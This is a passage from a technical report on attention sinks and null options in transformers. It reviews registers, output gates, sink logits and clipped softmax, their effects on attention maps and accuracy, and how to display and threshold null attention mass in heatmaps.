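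With a test-time register, DINOv2's object discovery score on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of the version trained with registers. Setting the register neurons to zero without moving their activity to a register lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The model relies on this activity being present somewhere, which is another reason not to suppress a sink without replacing it.

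Jiang and colleagues also tested the attention maps by turning each into an outline and measuring its overlap with the object's true outline. In OpenCLIP, the test-time register raised the overlap from 34.7% to 40.0%. In DINOv2, the overlap was 38.3% without registers, 38.9% with a test-time register and 33.9% with trained registers, although the trained version classified more pixels correctly. A map can therefore look cleaner without outlining the object better by every measure.

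They then added a register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a chat model that accepts images. Its average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and bright background patches disappeared from the maps of the answer's attention to the image. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model had attended to the wrong person when asked about "the man closest to us". The language model never received the register, so it evidently did not need the register's content for these benchmarks. *DEX-AR* (2026) supports this for individual words. In its examples, background patches with high attention had almost no gradient for a predicted word such as "cat", so small changes to them would barely affect the prediction.

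### Registers in models without artifacts

Registers can be useful in image generators even when there are no outliers to remove. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models that generate pixels directly. These models had no outlier patches, perhaps because their training loss covers every patch, leaving none free for storage. When the researchers added registers, some developed very long vectors, and image quality improved. With registers, the smallest model's FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was 5.30 instead of 7.39 after 200 epochs of training, and the largest model's was 2.02 instead of 2.35 after 600.

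The registers took on different roles. Probes on the registers with the longest vectors identified the image's category only about 2% of the time, while probes on some others did so about 90% of the time. The more informative registers also attended to different parts of a picture, such as a bird or the branch under it.

The settings that suit image recognition did not suit these generators. The smallest model did best with 32 registers, added only after the first four of its 12 layers. Earlier in training, its FID was 6.45 with that arrangement, 11.1 without registers, and 11.9 with 32 registers in every layer. Registers also worsened image quality in models that work on the compressed features of a pretrained vision model instead of on pixels.

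In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the importance of registers and outliers directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of active features, and removed the five most active features from each kind of token. This reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for outliers.

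That contrast is less informative than it looks. Removing the five *least* active register features had almost the same effect (47.05%), so the loss doesn't depend on what the removed features represent. The experiment also used the smallest DINOv2 model, where Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers. Varma and colleagues took the longest 2.37% of patch vectors in one layer, which may have been ordinary patches. Replacing whole registers with their average value gave a more useful result. Replacing one of the four had little effect, but replacing a second caused a large drop in similarity, so the model depends on its registers as a group.

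### The main objection to clean maps

People read the class token's attention map on the assumption that the model's summary of an image is a weighted average of its patches. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the *patch integration assumption*. Once a model has registers, the class token's output from the last attention layer has two parts:

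$$o_{\text{class}} = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} a_j v_j}_{\text{shown in the map}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{left out of the map}}$$

If much of the output comes from the registers, a clean attention map over the patches may explain very little of it. Lappe and Giese tested this on the four released DINOv2 models with registers, which have 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The class token attended mostly to patches in the two smaller models and more to registers in the two larger ones. In the largest model, the split varied widely between images, and for some images almost no attention went to the patches.

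Heavy attention to registers would not matter if they were no-op sinks or passed on the same thing for every image. The second seemed possible because the longest register in the largest model was almost identical across images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, but Lappe and Giese found that a few extreme coordinates caused this similarity. The model scales these coordinates down before computing attention, and its key and value matrices can filter them out, so the remaining coordinates can still carry information about the particular image.

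To measure how much each part contributed, they calculated the class token's output using only the patches, then using only the registers. They compared each version with the full output by *centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top} YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top} XX^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^{\top} YY^{\top})}}$$

X and Y each have one row per image, with the average row subtracted. Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar two images are in X, and YYᵀ does the same for Y. CKA is 1 if the two matrices have the same pattern of similarities, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

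In the two smaller models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly, so the patch integration assumption held. The match broke down as the models grew, and in the largest model the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was.

A classification test gave a similar result. Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full output, using one image from each of 1,000 ImageNet categories, and tested it on the patch-only output. It performed poorly for the two larger models. This evidence is weaker than the CKA result, which doesn't rely on a trained classifier. The classifier had learned from the sum of both parts, so removing one could lower its accuracy even if the patches held useful information.

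In an example Lappe and Giese give from the largest model, the attention map looks clean, but the cosine similarity between what the class token drew from the patches and the layer's total output is −0.0092, so the two vectors are almost at right angles. They say the gap is not this large for every image. A low cosine could also arise if the registers added the same large vector for every image, but that can't explain the CKA results across many images, because CKA subtracts the average first.

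In very large models, a last-layer attention map misses much of what formed the output even without registers, because the residual stream also carries the class token's earlier content past the last attention layer. In the largest DINOv2 model without registers, this earlier content dominated the output. The class token was already close to its final state before the last layer, so the map shows only a late correction. In the three smaller models, the class token changed sharply in the last layer, so the map covers much more of what formed the output.

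Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the earlier layers, and discouraging outlier patches directly during training. They did not train such a model, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Their findings concern the class token in one family of models and are not evidence against using registers to improve patch features for segmentation. The information in a register originally came from the image, but identifying which patches supplied it requires tracing attention through earlier layers.

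### Telling the two kinds of sink apart

Fesser and colleagues provide tests that can show whether a register, or any other sink, is passing something on. The first is the value-norm check, which they support with a bound. Suppose a sink receives at least 1 − ε of a query's attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The sink's own value vector v_s must then satisfy

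$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

If V is 1 and ε and δ are both 0.05, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most about 0.11. A no-op sink that takes nearly all the attention must therefore have a short value vector.

The second test detects broadcast sinks by checking whether a head sends nearly the same vector to every token. Fesser and colleagues put the head's output for each token in a row of a matrix U and calculate its *stable rank*:

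$$\text{stable rank}(U) = \frac{\lVert U \rVert_F^2}{\lVert U \rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of all the squared entries, and the denominator is the part of that sum along the strongest direction. The ratio is 1 if every row is a multiple of the same vector, and higher if the rows point in different directions.

They checked these signatures on artificial tasks where the correct behaviour was known. In the no-op task, a head had to leave some tokens unchanged and alter others. Tokens that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to a designated sink, compared with 1.2% for the others. The sink's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Fesser and colleagues then intervened on the sink:

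| Change to the sink | Error on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Block attention to it | 0.144 |

Blocking the sink made things worse because the head then had to mix in ordinary tokens.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to select one token and add a transformed copy of it to every position. Both layers gave over 90% of their attention to the selected token, and setting its value to zero in either layer ruined performance. Fesser and colleagues then replaced this value with that of the selected token from a different sequence. The swap made little difference in the first layer, but in the second it made the output closely match what the other sequence required. Despite the similar attention patterns, only the second layer's sink directly carried the content to be shared.

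Both kinds of sink, no-op and broadcast, also appear in pretrained vision transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Those in deeper layers had values of normal length and a stable rank close to 1. Zeroing a no-op sink's value barely affected the final patch representations, while zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed them substantially.

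However, replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. Most of what these sinks sent to the patches was therefore the same for every image. This qualifies the idea that outliers act as a global memory, because a probe can find information in a token even when other tokens hardly use that information. The result is consistent with Lappe and Giese, who measured what reached the class token and found differences between images, because a register could send a nearly constant signal to the patches and image-specific information to the class token.

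### What a hidden register can conceal

Fesser and colleagues also examined the largest DINOv2 model with four registers. The registers took nearly all the attention that had previously gone to sinks among the patches and the class token. Most of these register sinks were no-op sinks and a smaller group were broadcast sinks, so the registers had moved both kinds out of the image without eliminating either.

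Suppose a class token gives 60% of its attention to registers and 40% to patches. If the registers' value vectors are close to zero, almost all of the head's output comes from the patches, and the attention map over the patches represents its sources fairly. If the registers' value vectors have the same length as the patches', the map could omit more than half of the head's output. The two maps would look identical after rescaling.

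What a map can conceal by leaving out the null option depends on what that option can carry:

| Null option | What it can add to the output | What the map may conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-value sink | Nothing | How much attention the head withheld |
| Null token with a learned value | A fixed vector, scaled by the null mass | A contribution that is the same for every image |
| Register token | Information gathered from this image | Part of the basis for the model's output |

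Adding registers mainly to make attention maps readable may therefore produce cleaner maps that show less of the computation. An option with no content of its own avoids this risk, but if a model has to share information between tokens, it must do so some other way.

### What happened when gates replaced no-op sinks

Fesser and colleagues tested such an option by training large vision transformers with a gate on each coordinate of every head's output. A gate can't move information between tokens, so they also designed a *global pathway* that can. In each layer, it combines all the tokens into one vector and adds that vector to every token, with a separate gate controlling how much each token receives. The pathway has no position in the sequence, so no token can attend to it and it can't become a sink.

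Adding the pathway isn't enough to make a model use it. In the artificial broadcast task, a model with the pathway still gave 91% of its second-layer attention to one token. Fesser and colleagues then added a training penalty on the part of the attention output common to all tokens. The penalty reduced that share to 6% with almost the same error.

They trained four versions of a full-size model without labels for 50 epochs. The probe scores are accuracy on ImageNet and overlap with the true regions in two segmentation datasets, ADE20K and Pascal VOC 2012:

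| Version | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.602 | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 0.610 | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.549 | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.606 | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The gate eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks about 42-fold. Adding a gate to clean up attention maps could therefore produce more bright stripes than before. About half of the gated model's sinks were on the class token, and the rest were on image patches. Combining the gate with the pathway removed most of the extra sinks and gave the best segmentation scores. The version with the fewest sinks scored worst on all three probes, so a low sink count does not mean a model is good.

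Sinks were rare in all four versions. Each count covers 368 heads (16 in each of 23 layers), and even the gated model had sinks in only about 1% of them. The counts also depend on the definition of a sink, which required at least 90% of a head's queries to place half or more of their attention on the same token. When Fesser and colleagues required this of every query, the unmodified model had at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still increased under the stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56. For these counts, the researchers identified broadcast sinks by the length of their value vectors alone, without checking the stable rank.

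Each version was also trained only once. The two models with the pathway started with a different scaling of their attention and feed-forward outputs, which may partly explain the differences between them and the other two models.

A separate set of experiments compared gates with registers, training each version three times for 100 epochs. On Pascal VOC, the average score was 0.438 for the unmodified model, 0.499 with four registers, 0.480 with a gate on each coordinate, and 0.522 with both. The ADE20K scores, in the same order, were 0.166, 0.187, 0.186 and 0.200. Average ImageNet accuracy hardly differed, ranging from 69.3% to 69.5%. The added gain from using both fits the idea that gates and registers serve different functions. But Fesser and colleagues give no sink counts for these models, so it remains unclear whether the registers took over the broadcasting that shifts to the patches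 and the class token when a gate is used alone.

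## Measuring what the option costs in accuracy

Evidence is mixed on the common view that a null option slightly lowers a model's accuracy. McInerney and colleagues saw a small loss on the task their X-ray model was trained on, while several later studies of other models found no loss or a gain. Most of these differences are no more than a few points, so what they mean depends on how the researchers made the comparison.

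### What a fair comparison holds constant

In a fair comparison, the two models differ only in the null option. They train on the same data with the same amount of computation, and they have the same number of parameters. Data can matter far more than the option does. For example, GLoRIA's localization score fell by 13 points when McInerney and colleagues retrained it on a different dataset. Extra parameters tend to improve a model wherever they are added, so if the null option adds many, the researchers should shrink another part of the model or enlarge the baseline.

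A learning rate that suits ordinary softmax may not suit the alternative, so each version should get its own search over the same range of settings.

Two runs of the same design with different random seeds also end with different accuracies, because the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Training each version three or more times gives some idea of this spread.

The results should then cover the pretraining loss, accuracy on the pretraining task, and accuracy on downstream tasks, since one can improve while another gets worse. When Fu and colleagues added an output gate to a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, its loss got slightly worse (from 0.8152 to 0.8176 bits per byte of text), but its average over ten benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 40.4%.

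### How large a test set has to be

Suppose two models answer the same n questions, and on a share d of them exactly one model is right. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of about √(d/n). For a difference δ to stand out from chance at the usual 5% level, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors, which requires

$$n > \frac{1.96^2\, d}{\delta^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.2}{0.01^2} \approx 7{,}700$$

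for a one-point difference between models that split on 20% of the questions. Even with 7,700 questions, a true difference of one point would pass this test only half the time. Raising that to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which takes about 15,700 questions.

Few benchmarks are that large. MMLU comes close, with about 14,000 questions, but the mathematics benchmark GSM8K has only 1,319, so a difference in scores must reach 2.4 points under the same assumptions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the difference must be nearly seven points.

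The X-ray study used 1,000 image–report pairs, for which the threshold is 2.8 points. The token lowered local matching accuracy by 2.9 points and global accuracy by 1.0, so the local loss is borderline and the global one could easily be chance. (Each report contains several sentences, so there were more than 1,000 comparisons, but sentences from one report are not independent.)

This calculation covers only the chance variation due to the choice of test questions. Results also vary by chance between training runs, and a larger test set does not reduce that variation.

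### A sink token in small language models

Xiao and colleagues recommended a learned sink token for handling very long streams of text, so they also tested whether it hurt performance on ordinary text. They trained two language models with 160 million parameters each for 143,000 steps on the same data, one with the sink token and one without. The training losses followed similar curves, and the models performed about equally on seven benchmarks. With the sink token, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 45.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 62.2% to 62.6% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

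The largest readable gain, from 18.6% to 19.6% accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, is the least informative, because guessing among four answers would score about 25%. A model this small has little ability on these questions that a null option could damage.

Xiao and colleagues report only perplexity on a single book for the zero sink (softmax-plus-one). With the first four tokens kept, perplexity was almost the same as for the other two models. The experiment showed no loss in performance, but with one run of each model, a small loss could have gone undetected.

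### Clipped softmax and gates in BERT, OPT and ViT

The Qualcomm researchers whose two remedies Miller criticised wanted models that still work after compression to 8-bit numbers. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, describe both. Their clipped softmax stretches the ordinary weights ã_j slightly, then cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$a_j = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\tilde a_j + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0$$

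With ζ at 1 and γ at −0.03, every attention weight below 0.029 becomes exactly zero. Attention spread evenly over 128 tokens gives each one a weight of 0.008, so the whole row becomes zero and the head outputs nothing. The result depends only on how widely attention is spread, so a flat row becomes zero even if every key matches the query well.

Their other remedy is an output gate, computed from each token's vector by one small linear layer per head. The gate adds less than 0.009% to BERT's parameter count.

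Bondarenko and colleagues trained each version twice for each of three models: BERT, a small version of the language model OPT, and a small vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the averages before and after compression. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary softmax | Clipped softmax | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109M parameters | Perplexity | 4.49 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
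| OPT, 125M | Perplexity | 15.84 | 16.29 | 15.55 |
| ViT, 22M | ImageNet accuracy | 80.75% | 80.89% | 81.01% |
| BERT in 8 bits | Perplexity | 1,294 | 4.52 | 4.65 |
| OPT in 8 bits | Perplexity | 21.18 | 37.20 | 16.02 |
| ViT in 8 bits | ImageNet accuracy | 69.24% | 79.77% | 79.82% |

Before compression, only three of the six differences are large compared with the spread between runs. Clipped softmax improved BERT and the gate improved OPT, but clipped softmax made OPT worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. They are cautious about the gains, which did not appear under all settings. In larger OPT models, the gate lowered perplexity from 13.19 to 13.01 at 350 million parameters but raised it from 12.13 to 12.21 at 1.3 billion.

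When compressed to 8 bits, the ordinary ViT lost 11.5 points of accuracy and the gated one lost only 1.2. A comparison at full precision therefore misses most of the gate's benefit for anyone who plans to run a compressed model.

The gate's starting value also affects the result. Gates that began almost closed made the models much worse, and gates that began almost fully open behaved much like ordinary attention, including its outliers. Starting values between 0.25 and 0.9 worked for BERT, and between 0.1 and 0.5 for ViT. A measured drop in accuracy may therefore come from a poor starting value.

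### Gated attention at scale

The largest controlled study of a null option comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 variants of attention. Their main test model has 15 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.54 billion for any one token, because it sends each token through a few specialised feed-forward blocks called experts. They trained each variant on 400 billion tokens and, to be fair to the baseline, also enlarged it in three ways:

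| Change to the model | Parameters added (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79% | 52.92% |
| Twice as many key–value heads | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78% | 52.16% |
| Half as many query heads again | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45% | 53.30% |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84% | 52.54% |
| One output gate per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05% | 54.44% |
| One output gate per coordinate | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82% | 55.27% |

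One gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity about three times as much as the best enlarged baseline did, so the improvement is hard to attribute to model size.

Qiu and colleagues also trained dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing the feed-forward blocks to make room for the gate. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate had lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raised all six benchmark scores. MMLU rose from 59.10% to 59.61%, GSM8K from 69.07% to 70.20%, and HumanEval from 34.15% to 37.80%, which is only six more problems solved. None of these three gains would pass the test above by itself, but it is encouraging that all six scores rose.

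The gate also made training more stable. In a deeper model, doubling the learning rate raised the baseline's perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated model's stayed close to 7.3. In a longer run at the high rate, the baseline failed to train. A comparison at only the higher rate would therefore show a very large benefit, most of which would disappear when the baseline uses a suitable rate.

The two models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens scored almost the same on RULER, a long-text benchmark, at 32,000 tokens, the longest length they had trained on. The baseline scored 79.5% and the gated model 79.8%. Qiu and colleagues then extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they encode position. At that length the baseline scored 31.7% and the gated model 58.8%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the baseline's sinks adapt poorly to the changed encoding.

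Much of the improvement seems achievable without the ability to attend to nothing. The full gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate restricted to values between 0.5 and 1, which can never switch a head off. The first token's share stayed at 45.1%, yet perplexity fell to 5.900, about half of the full gate's gain. Rescaling every head's output to a standard size, which prevents outputs from shrinking toward zero, lowered perplexity to 5.847, or two thirds of the gain.

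The proposed explanation is that a head's value and output matrices normally act as a single linear step, and any non-linear function between them lets the head compute things a linear step can't. A large part of the gate's benefit therefore comes from this non-linearity rather than from letting the head attend to nothing.

The benefit may also shrink with longer training. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that gating helped one-billion-parameter models less when they were trained on five times the standard amount of data. In Qiu and colleagues' dense models, gating lowered perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.050 after 3.5 trillion, although the batch size and learning rate also differed.

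### Learned sinks with and without a first token

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes Xiaomi's tests of the same kind of sink logit that OpenAI uses in gpt-oss. The test model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 250 billion tokens. Limiting some of its layers to a window of 128 tokens lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.3% to 54.9%. Adding a sink logit to each head raised it to 58.3%, higher than with no window. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the model scored 54.7% with no window, 52.4% with the window and 56.1% with the window and sink. GSM8K accuracy was 36.9% with or without the sink.

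Comparing the two windowed models isolates the sink's effect, which is a gain of 3.4 points on MMLU. That gain is much larger than the sampling error for a test of that size, though Xiaomi reports no repeated runs.

Fu and colleagues tested the sink logit without a window, in models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters. At every size, it raised the average over ten benchmarks by 0.7 to 0.9 points and slightly improved the loss. But at one billion parameters, the whole gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The ordinary model scored 47% there, worse than random guessing, and the model with a sink scored 58%. On the other nine benchmarks, the average fell from 42.1% to 41.6%.

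### Engineering costs

A null option seldom adds enough parameters to matter. Softmax-plus-one adds none, and a sink logit adds one per head. In a standard layer with vectors of length 1,024, one null key and one null value add 2,048 parameters to about 12.6 million, although *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, warns that learned null keys and values add a significant number. A gate on every coordinate adds the most parameters, equal to 1.3% of Qiu and colleagues' large model, but it increased running time by less than 2%.

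The survey also lists the need to train from scratch as a drawback of learned biases. Gollapudi and colleagues avoided this by adding a sink logit during fine-tuning.

The harder problem is the attention kernel, the GPU program that computes attention. Fast kernels such as FlashAttention work through the scores in blocks and keep a running total for the softmax denominator. Liu, in *Implementing Flash-Attention with Softmax Offset (Sinks)*, shows that a learned sink needs only small changes. The forward pass adds the sink's term, b, to the denominator after the last block. Training also needs the gradient of the loss L with respect to b:

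$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\sum_i \frac{o_i \cdot g_i}{Z_i + b}$$

Here o_i is the output for query i, g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and Z_i is the sum of the exponentials of the real scores. FlashAttention already calculates o_i · g_i, so the extra computation is one sum per head.

Someone still has to make these changes in every kernel, and support has been uneven:

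- Hugging Face's *GptOss* documentation rules out PyTorch's standard attention function for these models and recommends FlashAttention or FlexAttention.
- vLLM (2025), a library for running language models, integrated special kernels to serve gpt-oss.
- Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, warned that FlashAttention 3 had no backward pass for sinks and was therefore unsuitable for training gpt-oss.

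FlexAttention, which lets developers modify attention scores without writing GPU code, now has a FlashAttention-4 version, according to PyTorch. FlexAttention has no direct way to add a sink to the softmax denominator, so Hugging Face corrects the output afterwards using the log-sum-exp, as Fu and colleagues do.

An output gate avoids the problem because it acts after the kernel has finished. A null token also avoids it, because the kernel treats the token as one more key and value. For a small research model, either is easier to add than a sink logit.

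### Does the option cost a little accuracy?

The table lists the studies in this report that compared performance on a real task with and without a null option. For studies with many results, it gives a representative one.

| Study | Model | Null option | Measure | Without | With | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McInerney and colleagues | GLoRIA, X-rays | Null token | Local matching accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | Worse |
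| Zhang and colleagues | English–German translation | ReLU attention | BLEU | 26.9 | 26.6 | Slightly worse |
| Zuhri and colleagues | 1.8B language model | Softpick | LAMBADA accuracy | 49.4% | 43.5% | Worse |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | BERT, OPT, ViT | Clipped softmax or gate | Perplexity or accuracy | – | – | Better in 6 of 8 comparisons |
| Xiao and colleagues | 160M language model | Sink token | Loss, seven benchmarks | – | – | About the same |
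| Gu and colleagues | Small language model | Learned key, zero value | Validation loss | 3.73 | 3.72 | About the same |
| Jiang and colleagues | LLaVA-Llama-3-8B | Test-time register | Eight-benchmark average | 46.2 | 46.2 | Same |
| Gao and colleagues | Weight-sparse language models | Sink logit | Loss | – | – | About the same |
| *MiniMax Sparse Attention* | 10B language model | Sink logit | Perplexity | – | – | No consistent change |
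| Lu and colleagues | Image captioning | Visual sentinel | CIDEr on COCO | 1.029 | 1.085 | Better |
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2 | Registers | ImageNet accuracy | 84.3% | 84.8% | Better |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | DINOv2, four sizes | Registers | ImageNet accuracy | – | – | Better by 0.4 to 0.7 points |
| Starodubcev and colleagues | Pixel diffusion, smallest | Registers | FID (lower is better) | 7.39 | 5.30 | Better |
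| Fesser and colleagues | Large vision transformer | Output gate | ImageNet accuracy | 60.2% | 61.0% | Better |
| Qiu and colleagues | 15B language model | Output gate | Perplexity | 6.026 | 5.761 | Better |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | 32B language model, short window | Sink logit | MMLU | 54.9% | 58.3% | Better |
| Fu and colleagues | 2B language model | Sink logit | Ten-benchmark average | 45.5% | 46.4% | Better |
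| Gollapudi and colleagues | Document search, 10,000 documents | Sink logit | Accuracy | 0.2% | 2.5% | Better |
| Luo and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-1B, attention residuals | Softmax-plus-one | Perplexity in 8 bits | 30.2 | 10.4 | Better |

Three of the 19 studies found a loss and ten found a gain, so the common claim that null options reduce accuracy is wrong as a general rule. But the count is biased in favor of null options, because researchers who propose a method choose its settings and are more likely to publish when it works. MiniMax's researchers, who were only deciding whether to use someone else's design, saw no consistent benefit.

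The results differ partly because some models already had a way to attend to nothing. Most language models use the first token for this, so a built-in option just replaces it and the loss barely changes. Xiaomi's windowed layers mostly had no access to that token, and the sink logit helped them a great deal. Sinks don't seem harmful in themselves. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that dividing the same attention capacity among fewer, larger heads strengthened sinks and also improved perplexity.

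The alternatives to softmax also change more than the fixed sum of the attention weights. Softpick probably loses accuracy because of its dead heads and its weak scores on long inputs, which don't affect a sink logit in the same way. Qiu and colleagues' controls suggest that much of the gate's gain comes from its non-linearity.

Unlike nearly all the other models, GLoRIA uses its attention output to compute a local matching score. In a language model, a head that contributes nothing leaves the residual stream unchanged, and other heads and layers can still supply the answer. GLoRIA's local score has no such backup, so a small loss in local matching would be a natural result of the token working as intended.

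Chance could also explain the X-ray study's losses in local and global accuracy, and this would be fairly easy to test. The matching task needs only X-rays and their reports, not marked regions, so researchers could hold back 16,000 pairs from MIMIC-CXR and train each version several times.

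## Reading and testing maps from a model that can opt out

A heatmap from a model with a null option leaves out part of the attention, so a reader needs the null mass as well as the picture. Suppose a model divides an X-ray into four regions and produces these weights for two sentences (invented figures):

| Sentence | Null mass | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
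| "There is a small right effusion." | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| "Comparison is made with the prior study." | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either sentence, renormalised | – | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Renormalising divides each region's weight by 1 − m, where m is the null mass, so that the regions sum to one. This gives the two sentences the same map, as does stretching the colours to the full range. Only the null mass shows that the second map describes a tenth of the attention.

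### Displaying the null mass

In the X-ray study, the null mass shared a colour scale with the image and often saturated the heatmap. Printing the null mass as a number beside the map avoids this. The software can also set the overlay's opacity to 1 − m, which would make the second sentence's map almost invisible.

A map for a whole sentence should come with the null mass of each word. For two words, an average of 0.5 could mean that both have a null mass of 0.5, or that one has 0.05 and the other 0.95. In the second case, the word with 0.05 contributes nearly all of the sentence's map. Averaging over heads hides the same kind of difference between heads.

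Null masses from images of different sizes need a correction. Since m/(1 − m) equals the exponential of the null score divided by the sum over the n real inputs,

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} + \ln n = s_0 - \ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{s_j}\Big)$$

The right-hand side depends on the average exponential, not on the number of inputs. In the earlier example, where every score was −7.3 and the null masses were 0.71 and 0.38, the corrected figure is about 7.3 for both images.

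### When to show no map

McInerney and colleagues suggested hiding the heatmap when the null mass is high, which requires a threshold. To choose one, a developer needs sentences for which a person has marked a region and sentences labelled as having nothing to mark. The second group should include ordinary findings paired with another patient's X-ray that doesn't show them. Otherwise, a null mass that responds only to words such as "no" and "clear" would appear to work.

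The developer picks the threshold on half of the cases and counts the errors on the other half. With 100 test cases of each kind, the results might look like this (again invented):

| Hide the map above | Useful maps hidden | Empty maps shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 35 |

A radiologist who will examine the whole X-ray anyway loses little when a map is missing, so 0.3 may suit that use best. But the counts are rough, since ten errors in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%.

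The developer should also count the errors separately for small findings, because a single threshold on null mass can wrongly hide their maps. Suppose there are 361 regions, the null scores 3, and each region scores 3 if the finding is visible there and −4 otherwise. A finding that covers 20 regions gives a null mass of 0.05, but one that covers a single region gives 0.43, although it matches the sentence just as well. A threshold of 0.3 would hide the map for the small finding, which is the one a reader is most likely to miss.

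### Deleting a sink's column

Most models have no null option, so a common shortcut is to find the attention sink, delete its column from the table of weights, and renormalise the rest. This recovers the pattern over the other inputs exactly, because deleting one column doesn't change the ratios between the others.

The shortcut is safe only for a no-op sink, so the value-norm check should come first. If the sink is a no-op, the deleted weight approximates the null mass and is worth displaying.

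Deleting sinks can substantially change the attention maps of chat models that accept images. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested ten such models. In the layer where sinks among the image patches were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. The researchers removed these sinks by editing the patches' keys. In the four models with sinks and full attention, the most attended patch was never inside the target box before the edit, but was inside it on 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model.

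Freeing this weight left attention on the target box unchanged, while the share going to the sink in the text rose by 0.10 to 0.21. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports the same in one example, where removing visual sinks that held 0.053 of the attention raised the text sinks' share by 0.051. Renormalising over the image alone therefore exaggerates how much the model attends to the remaining patches, so the deleted weight should be counted in the null mass.

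Another shortcut doesn't require finding the sink. *Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (2024) averages the maps for all the words in a model's answer, then subtracts this average from each word's map. This removes anything that stays bright for every word, but it would also remove an object that every word of the answer describes.

Neither shortcut can recover what the model would have learned with a null option, or restore the content that a patch lost when it became a sink. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes such a loss in a robot-control model, whose attention maps highlighted the same few cells in every frame. The average maps of different episodes correlated at 0.97. The developers added learned sinks with their own values, along with registers and other extra tokens, and the maps then followed the objects and the robot's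 grippers. They did not test the changes separately, so the learned sinks may not have caused the improvement.

Editing a model while it runs is riskier than editing its attention map. The key edit in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* lowered accuracy by up to seven points in two small models that had no visual sinks before the edit, until the researchers restricted it to the upper three quarters of the layers.

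### Does attention explain a model's output?

Even a map with no wasted weight may not explain the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that for attention weights to count as an explanation, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

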